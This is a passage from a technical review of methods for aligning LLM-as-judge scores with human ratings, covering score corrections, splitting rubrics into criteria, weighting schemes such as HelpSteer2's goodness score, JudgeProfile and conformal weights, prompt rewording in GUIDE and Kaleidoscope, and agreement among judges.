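| JudgeBench | Correctness | 666 | 78.9% | 67.6% | 70.7% | 79.1% |
| HANNA | Average of six criteria | 473 | 65.9% | 68.2% | 69.5% | 72.3% |

The gap on JudgeBench is large, but the gaps on Topical-Chat and MT-Bench are too small to mean much, and Topical-Chat had only 34 test conversations.

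The kind of score being predicted explains these results better than a shortage of data does, since SAJA beat the plain score on HANNA with 473 texts but lost on JudgeBench with 666. HANNA's score is an average of several criteria, so separate scores for several criteria should help. JudgeBench's score depends only on correctness, so scores for engagement or fluency mostly give the model something to overfit. HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings are also close to a single attribute, since their correlation with correctness is 0.943.

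The results also depend on the choice of model. Yamamoto and Kuroki always used a random forest for SAJA. In Kola and colleagues' own test on MT-Bench, the random forest also did worse than the uncorrected judge, scoring 75% against 78%, and only two of the six models beat the judge. The two papers therefore disagree less than their headline results suggest.

A random forest has to learn from the examples how to combine the judge's scores, whereas PRISM starts from the plain score and changes it only where the human ratings support a change. On Topical-Chat and JudgeBench, cross-validation chose the strongest penalty available, which left PRISM's scores almost the same as the plain ones, so they could be neither much worse nor much better. PRISM's gains over the plain score on the four tasks were at most 1.6 percentage points, and none was clearly different from zero.

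### Does splitting a rubric into criteria help?

The case against splitting comes mainly from RAND, a research organization. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) used five judges from OpenAI and Anthropic to compare a single rubric in one prompt with four more elaborate methods. They report that the single rubric cut the average absolute error, normalized across scales of different lengths, by 9 to 25 percentage points, and they recommend it as the default.

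That range mostly shows the advantage of a better judge, because it compares the single rubric with the same kind of prompt given to weaker judges, not with a split rubric. The 9 points are relative to GPT-4.1 nano on records of AI agents ordering DNA, and the 21 to 25 points are relative to Prometheus on HarmBench, where the judge decides whether a chatbot has carried out a harmful request.

The direct comparison also favors the single rubric, though the margin varies widely. Each cell shows the normalized error with the single rubric, then with the split rubric.

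| Judge | PERSUADE, 235 student essays | HarmBench, 596 chatbot responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 / 0.136 | 0.098 / 0.235 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 / 0.142 | 0.114 / 0.218 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 / 0.155 | 0.105 / 0.196 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 / 0.167 | 0.146 / 0.251 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 / 0.180 | 0.133 / 0.387 |

In the split version, a language model divided the rubric into two or three criteria with three parts each. Dev and colleagues then searched for the best weights on 85 synthetic texts. One language model wrote these texts, another scored them, and an expert checked the scores and corrected any that seemed wrong. Dev and colleagues suspect that the weights overfitted the synthetic texts. The split version's scores could also have the wrong average or spread, which would raise the absolute error even if they ranked the texts well. A correction fitted to human ratings could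 fix that, but Dev and colleagues didn't test one.

HarmBench is an especially poor fit for splitting. Its human score is how many of three people said the chatbot performed the harmful behavior. A refusal should get 0, but a weighted sum over nine parts could easily give it some credit for one of them.

Dev and colleagues also tested a different kind of splitting on 48 biology answers, each with its own list of 1 to 22 required items. The judge checked one item per request, and a program added up the results. This reduced the error for the three smaller judges, most of all for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error fell from 0.263 to 0.155, but slightly increased it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. With so few answers, most of these differences could be due to chance. On the DNA-ordering records, checking items one at a time was worse for all five judges.

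*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) gives independent evidence that the result depends on the rubric. On two essay tasks with fairly simple rubrics, one overall prompt produced better agreement with people than three of the four split versions. The study suggests that splitting is more useful for complicated rubrics. The rule for combining the criterion scores also matters. Pareto dominance, one of the rules used, ranks an essay above another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, so a single wrong criterion score can change the ranking.

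The table sets these tests side by side.

| Test | Judges | Human-rated texts for fitting | Effect of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kola and colleagues, SummEval | GPT-4.1 and three smaller models | Roughly 1,300 | Better |
| Yamamoto and Kuroki, SummEval and HANNA | Jev, Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemma 4 | About 850 to 1,300 | Better with the detailed rubric, mixed with the broad one |
| Yamamoto and Kuroki, four other tasks | Jev | 156 to 666 | Worse |
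| Hong and colleagues, essays | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models | 200 | Better, but with length as an extra input |
| Dev and colleagues, essays and HarmBench | Five, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | No real texts, only 85 synthetic ones with expert-checked scores | Worse |

The two essay tests are the closest match because both used student essays with one overall human score from 1 to 6 and included GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Splitting helped when researchers fitted the combination to 200 human-scored student essays and hurt when they had only synthetic texts. But the tests also differed in other ways, above all in RULERS's use of length, so we can't tell how much the student essays contributed. Hong and colleagues also tested a method that scores each trait separately without fitting anything to human scores. It beat the plain score on ASAP 2.0 with all four judges, but on SummHF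 with GPT-4o-mini its kappa was only 0.09, compared with 0.33 for the plain score.

Splitting the score into criteria should therefore help most when people's overall score is itself built from those criteria, as on SummEval and HANNA. If the researcher knows how it was built, as with G-Eval, equal or fixed weights may be enough. If not, the way to combine the criteria has to come from human ratings, and detailed rubrics need at least a few hundred of them. A single score is safer when the target is one attribute or a general preference, or when there are few or no human ratings. WebNLG doesn't fit this pattern well, because its human score is the sum of three ratings, yet RULERS gained only 0.05 there over the corrected plain score.

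A researcher with a calibration set can use cross-validation to choose between a corrected plain score and a model that also uses the criterion scores. PRISM's penalty suggests a way to combine the two, by starting from the plain score and letting the criterion scores adjust it only as far as the human ratings justify. None of the three methods does this with criterion scores.

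## Where the weights come from: HelpSteer2's goodness score, JudgeProfile and later methods

A researcher who splits a rubric into criteria but doesn't know how people combined them needs a source for the weights. Recent studies use four: a regression on human ratings, a search for the weights that do best on a preference benchmark, a prompt asking a language model which criteria matter, and the certainty of each of the judge's verdicts.

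### Regression on human ratings

Wang and colleagues' regression for predicting helpfulness in HelpSteer, the 2023 dataset, explained 73.0% of the variance. Correctness has a correlation of 0.8525 with helpfulness, so it alone explains 0.8525² = 72.7%. Coherence, complexity and verbosity together add only 0.3 percentage points. Each made a statistically significant contribution, but with 37,120 answers, even a contribution too small to matter can be significant.

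Coherence would explain 40% of the variance if it were the only input, since its correlation with helpfulness is 0.635. It adds almost nothing to correctness because coherent answers tend to be correct as well. With only these two inputs, both rescaled to the same spread, the weight on coherence is

weight = (0.635 − 0.8525·ρ) / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between correctness and coherence. For coherence to add as little as it does, ρ must be between about 0.70 and 0.79. At 0.70 the weight is +0.07, and at 0.78 it is −0.08. A small change in how often incoherent answers are also wrong would therefore turn a slight reward for coherence into a slight penalty, even if raters felt the same about coherence as before.

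In smaller datasets, sampling error makes this worse. The standard error of each weight is proportional to 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between two criteria. This factor is 1.4 when ρ is 0.7 and 3.0 when ρ is 0.943. In the second case, a researcher needs nine times as many rated texts to estimate the weights as precisely as if the criteria were uncorrelated. The predictions can still be good, because an error that makes one weight too high usually makes the other too low.

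A regression weight measures how much an attribute adds to a prediction once the other inputs are known, in one set of texts, not how much people value that attribute. In HelpSteer2, where nearly every answer is coherent, a low weight on coherence wouldn't mean that readers don't care about it. If raters score coherence less reliably than correctness, the regression also attributes some of coherence's effect to correctness.

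### The goodness score

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues needed a single number to decide which of several answers a chatbot should learn from. They used

goodness = 0.65·helpfulness + 0.8·correctness + 0.45·coherence

and chose these weights because they best separated the preferred answers from the rejected ones in RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning.

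Suppose one answer gets 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and 4 for coherence, and another gets 4, 3 and 4.

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Goodness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1.95 + 3.2 + 1.8 = 6.95 |
| Second answer | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2.6 + 2.4 + 1.8 = 6.80 |

The first answer scores higher despite its lower helpfulness rating, because the formula counts a point of correctness as much as 1.23 points of helpfulness. The formula also counts correctness twice, since a false statement lowers the helpfulness rating too.

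Such reversals should be rare because helpfulness and correctness are strongly correlated in HelpSteer2. But when one occurs, two rounds of the training favor different answers. In the first round, Wang and colleagues trained the chatbot to prefer whichever answer people had rated more helpful, which would be the second answer here. In the next round they used goodness, which favors the first answer.

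The weights fit the kinds of pairs in RewardBench. If many of its rejected answers contain reasoning errors, a search for the best weights will favor correctness, whatever HelpSteer2's raters cared about. RewardBench also can't provide an independent test of weights chosen on it.

An attribute's effect on which answer wins also depends on how much its ratings vary. Coherence has more than half the weight of correctness, but its ratings have about half the spread. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of the attribute's ratings gives 0.29 for coherence and 1.02 for correctness, so coherence has much less effect than its weight alone would suggest.

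### JudgeProfile: weights on 87 attributes

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) fitted weights to the judge's own assessment of each answer. Twenty-one judges compared 50,013 pairs of answers, drawn from 17 public datasets, on 87 attributes ranging from factual accuracy to humor. The judges made each comparison in a separate request, once with the answers in each order. An attribute counts as +1 if the judge picks answer A both times, −1 if it picks B both times, and 0 otherwise.

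A logistic regression then predicts which answer is better overall:

probability that A is better = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is an attribute comparison, each w is its weight, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns the sum into a probability. In one pair about home workouts, nearly all the judges found A more insightful and B more specific. With weights of 0.5 on insight and 0.3 on specificity, and nothing else in the sum, A would have a 55% chance of being the better answer. Swapping the weights would give B that 55% chance instead.

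Cao and colleagues fitted separate weights for each judge on each dataset, using three-quarters of the pairs and testing on the rest. Each pair is labelled only with which answer is better overall. The labels came from people in nine datasets, AI models in two, and benchmarks in six, where a label may depend on whether an answer is verifiably correct. About two-thirds of the 11,765 test pairs have human labels. The only human ratings of any of the 87 attributes come from a small study in which seven people answered two or three attribute questions about each of 23 pairs. The weights therefore correct how a judge combines its attribute comparisons, but there was no broad check that those comparisons match people's judgments.

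Averaged over judges and datasets, agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Part of this gain comes from RM-Bench, where accuracy rose by 29 points. Cao and colleagues used only pairs in which the better answer was plain and the worse one longer and heavily formatted, so the regression could raise accuracy there by penalizing length and formatting. Without RM-Bench, the average gain is 4.0 points.

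The gain on human labels varied just as much, with 16.5 points on MT-Bench and only 0.1 on HelpSteer2. The MT-Bench figure may be too high, because some of the benchmark's 80 questions could appear in both the training and the test pairs. On JudgeBench, where the label depends on correctness, accuracy fell by 2.4 points on average, and for Kimi K3 it fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. Kimi K3's overall verdict was already very accurate there, and 463 training pairs are few for fitting 87 weights.

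### Six weights against six criteria in the rubric

For four of the judges, Cao and colleagues took the six attributes with the largest weights on each dataset. In one method, they wrote these attributes into a rubric and asked the judge for a verdict. In the other, they kept the judge's separate comparisons on the six attributes and fitted new weights.

| Judge | No adjustment | Six attributes in the rubric | Six fitted weights | Difference between the last two |
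|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79% | 66.83% | 68.58% | +1.75 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74% | 68.14% | 70.94% | +2.80 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79% | 73.33% | 73.26% | −0.07 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.91% | 68.07% | 70.69% | +2.62 |

The gap for Qwen3.5-27B is about eight test pairs, so the two methods tie there. Cao and colleagues explain the other three gaps by arguing that a rubric names the criteria but leaves the judge to decide how much each counts and what to do when they conflict. The regression learns both from the labels, and it can also learn that an attribute counts against an answer, as extra length does on RM-Bench.

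But the rubric used the labels only to choose the attributes, while the regression also used them to set the weights, with about 2,000 training pairs per dataset. The regression also benefits from comparisons in both orders, which cancel out some of the judge's preference for answers in a certain position. A fairer comparison would use a rubric that includes the priorities the regression found.

Fitting weights is less useful with fewer labels. With 32 labels per dataset, fitting weights on all 87 attributes left two of the four judges less accurate than making no adjustment. With 256 labels, all four improved by 1.7 to 4.1 points and did better than versions of the same judges fine-tuned on those labels. With all the labels, fine-tuning did better for three of the four.

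### The same attributes, different weights

The weights are less dependable than the predictions. Cao and colleagues also fitted weights to each judge's own overall verdicts, to describe what the judge seemed to favor. When they pooled all the datasets, split the data in half and fitted each half separately, the two sets of weights correlated at 0.84 to 0.97. Their estimates of this repeatability within single datasets ranged from 0.19 to 0.78, with 0.60 for HelpSteer2. Human labels are probably harder to fit than a judge's own verdicts, so weights fitted to them may be even less stable.

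More data can't remove the differences between datasets. The answer that judges found more verbose was preferred 79% of the time in Nectar, whose labels come from an AI model, but only 27% of the time in the PPE Best-of-K benchmark. The answer judged more correct was preferred more often than not in all 17 datasets. A positive weight on correctness is therefore safer than a weight on length, which could be fitted to one dataset and make scores less accurate on another.

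New weights also can't correct a wrong attribute comparison. Cao and colleagues emphasize that judges who disagreed overall still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, but this counts only comparisons where each judge gave the same answer in both orders. When judges saw only one order, agreement was 69.5%. Even among the consistent comparisons, agreement was only about 65% for factual accuracy and final-answer correctness, which are among the attributes that matter most.

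### Asking a model which criteria matter

Some rubrics are written for a single question, so there are no earlier ratings to fit weights to. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (October 2026), Yang, Pan and colleagues get the weights from a language model instead. In their method, importance-aware weighting, they show GPT-4.1 the question and the rubric and ask which of two criteria is more important. They ask about every pair in both orders and treat the two criteria as equally important if the answers conflict.

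If one criterion wins, the method records that it should have α times the weight of the other, where α is a fixed number above 1. These ratios fill a table A with a row and a column for each criterion, and the weights w are the solution of

A·w = λ·w

for the largest possible λ. If all the ratios are consistent, this reproduces them exactly. If GPT-4.1 says that accuracy matters more than tone, tone more than format, and format more than accuracy, no weights can satisfy all three, and the solution is a compromise. When the inconsistency is large, the method asks GPT-4.1 to reconsider every pair once.

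One of the researchers' examples asks for the capital of France. A correct answer meets only the criterion for accuracy, while a wrong one meets the other two, for a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, the wrong answer wins by 2/3 to 1/3. If accuracy beats each of the other criteria and α is 3, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the correct answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

Importance-aware weighting picked the preferred answer more often than equal weights did on six benchmarks. The largest relative gain, 5.79%, was on a test of precise instruction-following, where accuracy rose from 72.0% to 76.2%, or 4.2 percentage points. The smallest gain was 1.3 points. Some of the benchmarks are small. ResearchQA has 169 pairs, so its gain of 2.9 points means about five more correct choices. The researchers also chose α and the threshold for reconsidering separately for each benchmark,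 which may have inflated the gains a little.

Knowing which criteria matter may not be the main source of the improvement. The table averages accuracy over the six benchmarks.

| Source of the weights | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 73.0% |
| GPT-4.1 assigns all the weights at once | 73.2% |
| Less weight for criteria whose verdicts overlap | 74.7% |
| Importance-aware weighting | 75.7% |

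The third method only avoids rewarding an answer several times for the same quality. It doesn't take importance into account, yet it achieves well over half of the improvement. A rubric writer could get some of the same benefit by merging overlapping criteria.

### Weighting each verdict by its certainty

In October, several of the same researchers also proposed weights that depend on the judge's certainty. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the judge check each criterion six times, with the question worded differently each time. If the verdict changes with the wording, the criterion gets less weight for that answer.

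The size of the reduction comes from conformal calibration, which ranks a new case against labelled ones. For each of about 2,000 labelled verdicts, the method measures the gap s between the share of "yes" verdicts and the label, which is 1 or 0. For a new verdict there is no label, so it measures the gap from the majority verdict. The weight, before rescaling so that all the weights add up to 1, is

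weight = (1 + number of labelled verdicts with a gap of at least s) / (1 + number of labelled verdicts)

Suppose the judge outputs yes five times out of six, so the gap is 1/6, and 300 of 2,000 labelled verdicts have a gap at least that large. The weight is then 301/2,001, or about 0.15. If the judge outputs yes all six times, the gap is 0 and the weight is always 1, even if the verdict is wrong.

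Pan and colleagues prove that, if the new case resembles the labelled ones, the probability that a verdict is correct and also gets a weight of α or less is at most α, for any α between 0 and 1. They note that a wrong verdict is not guaranteed to get a low weight. A judge that misreads a criterion the same way under every wording keeps its full influence.

In this proof, "correct" also means only that a verdict matches GPT-5-mini's label. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) generated these labels in *RUBRIC-ARROW* as training data for another judge, and kept only the pairs in which GPT-5-mini's verdicts gave the preferred answer the higher score. The guarantee therefore applies only to those selected cases, and a mistake that both models make would count as correct.

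The table averages accuracy over five preference benchmarks.

| Judge | Equal weights, one wording | Equal weights, majority of six | Conformal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.7% | 72.5% | 77.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.1% | 73.2% | 76.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 73.1% | 73.7% | 76.2% |

Majority voting accounts for a fifth to a quarter of the gain, and the weights account for the rest. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the largest single gain, from 62.5% to 75.9% on precise instruction-following, but its baseline was unusually low. The smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash reached 71.9% with equal weights in Yang and colleagues' test on the same benchmark.

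Both methods can show that a weighted score picks the preferred answer more often, but without human ratings of the criteria, neither can show that the weights match people's priorities or that the judge's verdict on each criterion is right. GPT-4.1 might give accuracy a high weight for the same reason a human reader would, or its weights might work mainly because they break up groups of overlapping criteria. A preference between two answers also can't show whether their scores are too high or too low, because it only ranks them. Settling these questions would require people to judge each criterion and give an overall rating for the same answers.

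### Do equal weights do nearly as well?

In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that adding up standardized inputs often predicts nearly as well as a fitted regression, and sometimes better on new cases. The researcher still has to choose relevant inputs and know whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Equal weights have no estimation error, which helps when there are few ratings.

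How much the weights matter depends on how closely the criteria move together. If k criteria have the same spread and every pair correlates at ρ, the correlation between a weighted sum and an equally weighted one is

1 / √(1 + c²·(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ + k·ρ))

where c is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. For three criteria with weights of 3, 1 and 1, this gives 0.87 if the criteria are unrelated, 0.96 if they correlate at 0.5, and 0.99 if they correlate at 0.9.

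A search on RewardBench produced the weights in HelpSteer2's goodness score, and they rank HelpSteer2's answers almost exactly as equal weights would. Goodness has a correlation of about 0.998 with a plain sum of the helpfulness, correctness and coherence ratings, assuming that correctness and coherence correlate at about 0.5, as helpfulness and coherence do. In the tests of PRISM, G-Eval's equal weights did better than every fitted correction when Sol was the judge.

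The October studies fit Dawes's result less well. Equal weights came within 0.2 points of the weights that GPT-4.1 assigned directly, but scored 2.6 points below importance-aware weighting and 3.2 to 6.6 points below conformal weighting. The studies' rubrics consist of yes/no criteria, often written to be as independent as possible, so the weights have more effect. Conformal weights also change from answer to answer with the judge's certainty, unlike the weights Dawes considered.

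Ties add to the disadvantage of equal weights. Under equal weights, two answers that each meet four of six yes/no criteria get the same score, and both studies give half credit for a tie. Unequal weights can break the tie, but so can finer scores on each criterion with the weights unchanged. Jiang and colleagues replace each yes or no with the judge's probability of "yes" minus its probability of "no." Pan and colleagues could have tested something similar by averaging the six verdicts instead of taking the majority, which would show how much of their gain depends on conformal weights.

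JudgeProfile's main comparisons don't include equal weights. Adding them would require deciding whether each attribute counts for or against an answer, and for verbosity that depends on the dataset.

### Training models on weighted scores

A small change in weights could matter more when a chatbot is trained to raise its scores. If a heading counts as much as a correct fact, the chatbot can improve its score by adding headings.

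Yang et al. and Pan et al. each trained chatbots with equal weights and with their own methods. The table shows how often these chatbots beat a fixed opponent on Arena-Hard.

| Chatbot | Method tested | Before training | Equal weights | Tested method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Importance-aware | 25.9% | 27.6% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Importance-aware | 51.9% | 56.2% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Importance-aware | 73.5% | 74.5% | 76.5% |
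| Qwen 3 8B | Conformal | – | 61.9% | 76.5% |
| GLM 4 9B | Conformal | – | 30.0% | 48.7% |

Both methods did better than equal weights every time, though the gain for Qwen3-4B is small enough to be due to chance. Since an LLM judge picks the winning answers on Arena-Hard, these figures don't show that people would prefer the new answers.

Pan and colleagues also tested the chatbots on 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, where scores don't depend on a judge's taste. Qwen 3 8B scored 65.7% after training with conformal weights and 55.1% with equal weights, and GLM 4 9B scored 50.0% and 33.3%. These differences are large, but the results don't include the chatbots' scores before training, so it isn't clear how much conformal weights improved them and how much equal weights held them back. Repeating the training several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

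HelpSteer2's training results are mixed. Wang and colleagues used the goodness score in two training methods, with attribute scores from a reward model trained on the human ratings. In iterative DPO, the chatbot wrote ten answers to each of 20,000 prompts and learned to prefer the answer with the highest goodness to the one with the lowest. PPO used goodness directly as the reward. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, PPO lowered the score from 0.603 to 0.563, even though correctness had the largest weight. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions. Iterative DPO hardly changed the score from the previous round. Wang and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with other weights for comparison, so the chosen weights of 0.65, 0.8 and 0.45 may have had little to do with either result.

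HelpSteer2 also tested SteerLM, which avoids weights by training the chatbot to write answers with requested attribute scores. The paper requested 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence but 2 for complexity and verbosity, because this gave better answers than requesting 4 for everything. The best SteerLM version scored 8.28 out of 10 on MT-Bench, against 8.13 for PPO and 8.09 for iterative DPO, but it did no better than either on Arena-Hard.

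## Changing what the judge is shown: revised wording and human-rated examples

Corrections and weights start from scores the judge has already given. If the judge misreads a criterion, a researcher can instead change the prompt, either by rewording the criterion or by adding example texts with their human ratings. The largest gain from rewording comes from a study that seems to have tested its new rubric on the same texts used to revise it. Other attempts produced much smaller gains.

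### GUIDE: starting with the state of the discussion

In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) developed an AI facilitator for three-person text discussions. After each participant's message, the facilitator could post a message or stay silent. An LLM judge compared pairs of possible facilitator responses, and its verdicts helped determine which rules stayed in the facilitator's instructions.

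To check the judge, 20 raters compared pairs of responses at 50 points in recorded discussions. Each pair got four votes. A response with at least three votes was counted as preferred, and an even split was counted as a tie. With the first rubric, the judge agreed with these results with a kappa of only 0.29. Training with that judge also produced a rule that no rater had endorsed, which was that the facilitator should speak each time a set number of messages had passed.

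Liu and colleagues examined where the judge and the raters agreed and disagreed, and found that the raters were considering the state of the discussion before they evaluated either response. The new rubric makes this a separate first step, in which the judge picks one of six states and quotes messages as evidence. The judge then scores how well the timing of each response suits that state, from 1 to 5.

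| State | Typical sign | What the facilitator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Productive | People respond to each other's reasons | Stay silent |
| Opening or shallow | People state preferences without reasons | Ask for reasons or bring in other options |
| Confused | People disagree about what someone proposed | Restate the proposals |
| Stalled | Nobody has written for a long time | Ask one person a question by name |
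| Unproductive | People make pointed remarks or talk past each other | Describe the disagreement neutrally |
| Settled | People agree after exchanging reasons | Confirm briefly and move on |

Suppose three people name the same charity in the second minute without giving reasons, and the facilitator stays silent. A judge following a general rule against interrupting would approve of the silence. Under the new rubric, the judge would count it as a fault because the discussion is still shallow.

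Messages also get a content score with fixed limits. A message that misdescribes the discussion can score at most 2 out of 5, however polite or concise it is.

With this rubric, the judge matched the raters on 40 of the 50 points, for a kappa of 0.70, and all ten mismatches were on ties. The judge matched individual votes 66% of the time, while two raters matched each other 47% of the time. Any judge that predicts the majority has this advantage, so the gap doesn't mean the judge is better than a person. For example, when raters split three to one, the majority answer matches 75% of the votes, but only half of the pairs of raters agree.

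### Testing on the texts used for revision

Liu and colleagues do not describe a separate test set for the judge, so the 0.70 appears to come from the same 50 points they studied when rewriting the rubric. A rewrite can fix the judge's mistakes on those points without improving it elsewhere. For example, the new rubric limits the content score of a message that moves on too quickly from someone's departure with words such as "with X gone, let's continue." If that rule came from one of the 50 points, it would correct that case and perhaps very few others.

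Agreement of 80% and a kappa of 0.70 imply that chance agreement was about one-third. If chance agreement was the same for the first rubric, that rubric matched the raters on about 26 of the 50 points, and the revision added about 14 matches. Some of this gain probably carries over to other discussions, because the six states would apply to almost any group discussion, but we can't tell how much from the 50 points.

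Trying many versions causes a similar problem even if nobody looks at individual mistakes. Suppose 20 wordings are equally good, and each would match the raters on 60% of new texts. In a test on 50 texts, each wording's score would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will be about 73% on average. A researcher who chose that wording and published its score would be reporting an improvement that would not hold on new texts.

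A fresh test on another 50 of the 3,730 such points in the recorded discussions would have needed only 200 more votes. Even then, the 95% margin on a kappa of 0.70 would have been about ±0.17.

Live discussions give some indirect evidence. The judge preferred the new facilitator to versions with expert-written instructions in 61.4% of comparisons, counting ties as half. Participants who used the new facilitator reported less friction than an earlier group that used the expert versions (1.42 against 1.60 on a five-point scale). But they rated it 0.30 points lower for making the discussion productive, and their lower expectations beforehand explain only part of that difference. The judge evaluated one moment at a time, so it couldn't assess how a facilitator that often stays silent comes across over a whole discussion.

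### Kaleidoscope: rewording for two raters

Tan, Jaggi and colleagues (2026) had much less success with rewording in *Project KALEIDOSCOPE*, even though they too tested on the texts they used for development. The project comes mainly from GovTech, a Singapore government agency, and produced a tool that lets teams test their own chatbots. Two raters labelled 108 answers from four chatbots on 14 criteria, including empathy, structure and verbosity. The researchers compared each judge with each rater separately and averaged the two kappas.

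At first, each request covered a whole group of related criteria. In the group for tone and style, the best kappa among eight judges was 0.82 for bias and 0.65 for clarity, but only 0.22 for fluency and 0.17 for coherence. No judge was best on every criterion.

The researchers then rewrote the grouped prompts, adding stricter definitions, descriptions of typical failures and warnings against giving a favorable label by default. Later versions added examples and explicit checks. The best average kappa for tone and style hardly changed, and the best for relevance fell by about a fifth. The later rounds should have had an advantage because there were several new wordings to choose from, so this is fairly strong evidence that the rewriting didn't help.

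Two other designs did slightly better. In one, each request covered a single criterion. In the other, a language model expanded a short description of the criterion into a full prompt for the judge.

| Criterion | Kappa in a grouped request | Best kappa with the new design | New design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.485 | 0.559 | One criterion per request |
| Verbosity | 0.337 | 0.376 | One criterion per request |
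| Structure | 0.514 | 0.548 | Expanded prompt |
| Specificity | 0.366 | 0.336 | Expanded prompt |

With 108 answers, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.08, so chance could explain all of these differences. The researchers also tried three wordings each for empathy and verbosity and used the best. The other two wordings for verbosity reached 0.33 and 0.34, about the same as the grouped request. The paper's main text says grouping criteria "substantially degraded performance," but the appendix describes the gains from separate requests as modest, and these results support only that description. Rao and Callison-Burch likewise found that separate requests rarely changed accuracy.

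More detailed descriptions did not reliably produce better expanded prompts. The best prompt for structure came from a detailed description, but the best prompt for specificity came from a brief one. Descriptions with labelled examples did not produce the best prompt for either attribute.

The two raters agreed much more on structure (kappa 0.67) than on specificity (0.32). On specificity, the judge's average kappa with them was 0.37 in the grouped request, so it agreed with the raters about as well as they agreed with each other. New wording for the judge can't settle a question the raters disagree on. The raters would first need a clearer definition of specificity and would then have to relabel the answers.

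Averaging the two kappas, rather than publishing both, also hides whether the judge agrees with one rater much more than the other. If the judge copied one rater's specificity labels exactly, its average kappa would be (1 + 0.32)/2 = 0.66, even though its kappa with the other rater would be only 0.32.

The finished tool uses a judge's scores only if the judge has a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) above 0.5 against human labels. A judge can easily pass this test by chance when people have labeled only a few answers. By default, people review 20% of the answers, which is six in a test of 30. If three of the six deserve one label and three deserve another, a judge that guesses at random will pass about a third of the time.

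### Judges that agree with each other

Human ratings are expensive, but relying on agreement among several judges to accept a new wording can mislead a team, as the *Agreement Without Alignment* experiment showed. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* examines this problem with 15 unmodified judges and 27 trained variants. The table shows average correlations for five of the unmodified judges on 1,182 answers, in eight Indian languages, to questions about health, finance and everyday life. Three people rated each answer.

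| Criterion | Between two judges | Between two raters | Between a judge and a rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, the judges agreed with each other about as well as the raters agreed with each other, but the judges and raters agreed much less. If both groups were scoring the same quality with unrelated errors, a judge and a rater would correlate at about √(0.356 × 0.357) ≈ 0.356 on linguistic acceptability. The actual correlation was 0.207, so random noise doesn't explain the gap. Dividing the actual correlation by the expected one suggests that what the judges have in common correlates at only 0.58 with what the raters have in common. The same calculation gives 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality, the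 one criterion with verifiable requirements.

Averaging several judges' scores reduces the errors that differ between them, but not the ones they share. On linguistic acceptability, a human rater's scores correlated at about 0.43 with the average of the other two. A single judge's scores correlated at about 0.25 with that average, and the average of five judges reached 0.38. The paper's extrapolation implies that even an unlimited number of similar judges would reach only about 0.40. On task quality, averaging two judges was enough to exceed a single rater's correlation.

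### Rated examples or a rescaled judge?

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* also tests ways to bring judges' scores closer to human ratings, using 405 answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Three open models scored the answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. The table shows the correlation with human ratings over all four criteria for the best variant of each approach.

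| Version of the judge | Sarvam-M | Gemma 3 | Aya Expanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.106 | 0.124 | 0.011 |
| Original, with up to three rated examples in the prompt | 0.184 | 0.166 | 0.019 |
| Fine-tuned on human ratings | 0.127 | 0.164 | 0.098 |
| Fine-tuned on ratings, then on preferences | 0.136 | 0.155 | 0.107 |
| Trained, with rated examples in the prompt | 0.184 | – | – |

The paper's "calibrated judge", shown in the last row, is a trained Sarvam-M with two or three human-rated examples in the prompt. Its scores are not rescaled. Its correlation of 0.184 is higher than the 0.123 for GPT-5.5 without examples, but its scores explain only 3.4% of the variance in the ratings.

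The original Sarvam-M, given examples but no training, did as well as the trained version. The trained version was better only on the separate criteria, where all four correlations rose, while examples alone left completeness about the same. Examples also helped Gemma 3, although fine-tuning helped about as much. They did almost nothing for Aya Expanse, which gained far more from training. So the evidence for examples comes mainly from one model.

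The paper compares 0.184 with a correlation of 0.474 between raters, but the 0.474 is for task quality in the other dataset. The health ratings don't record who gave them, so nobody can calculate how well those raters agreed or how high a judge's correlation could go.

The examples might only have corrected how the judge used the scale. To check this, the researchers fitted a straight-line correction to each criterion for trained judges without examples, using some of the human-rated answers. They then measured the correlation on the remaining answers.

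| Rated answers used for the correction | Sarvam-M | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.136 | 0.154 |
| 5 | 0.044 | – |
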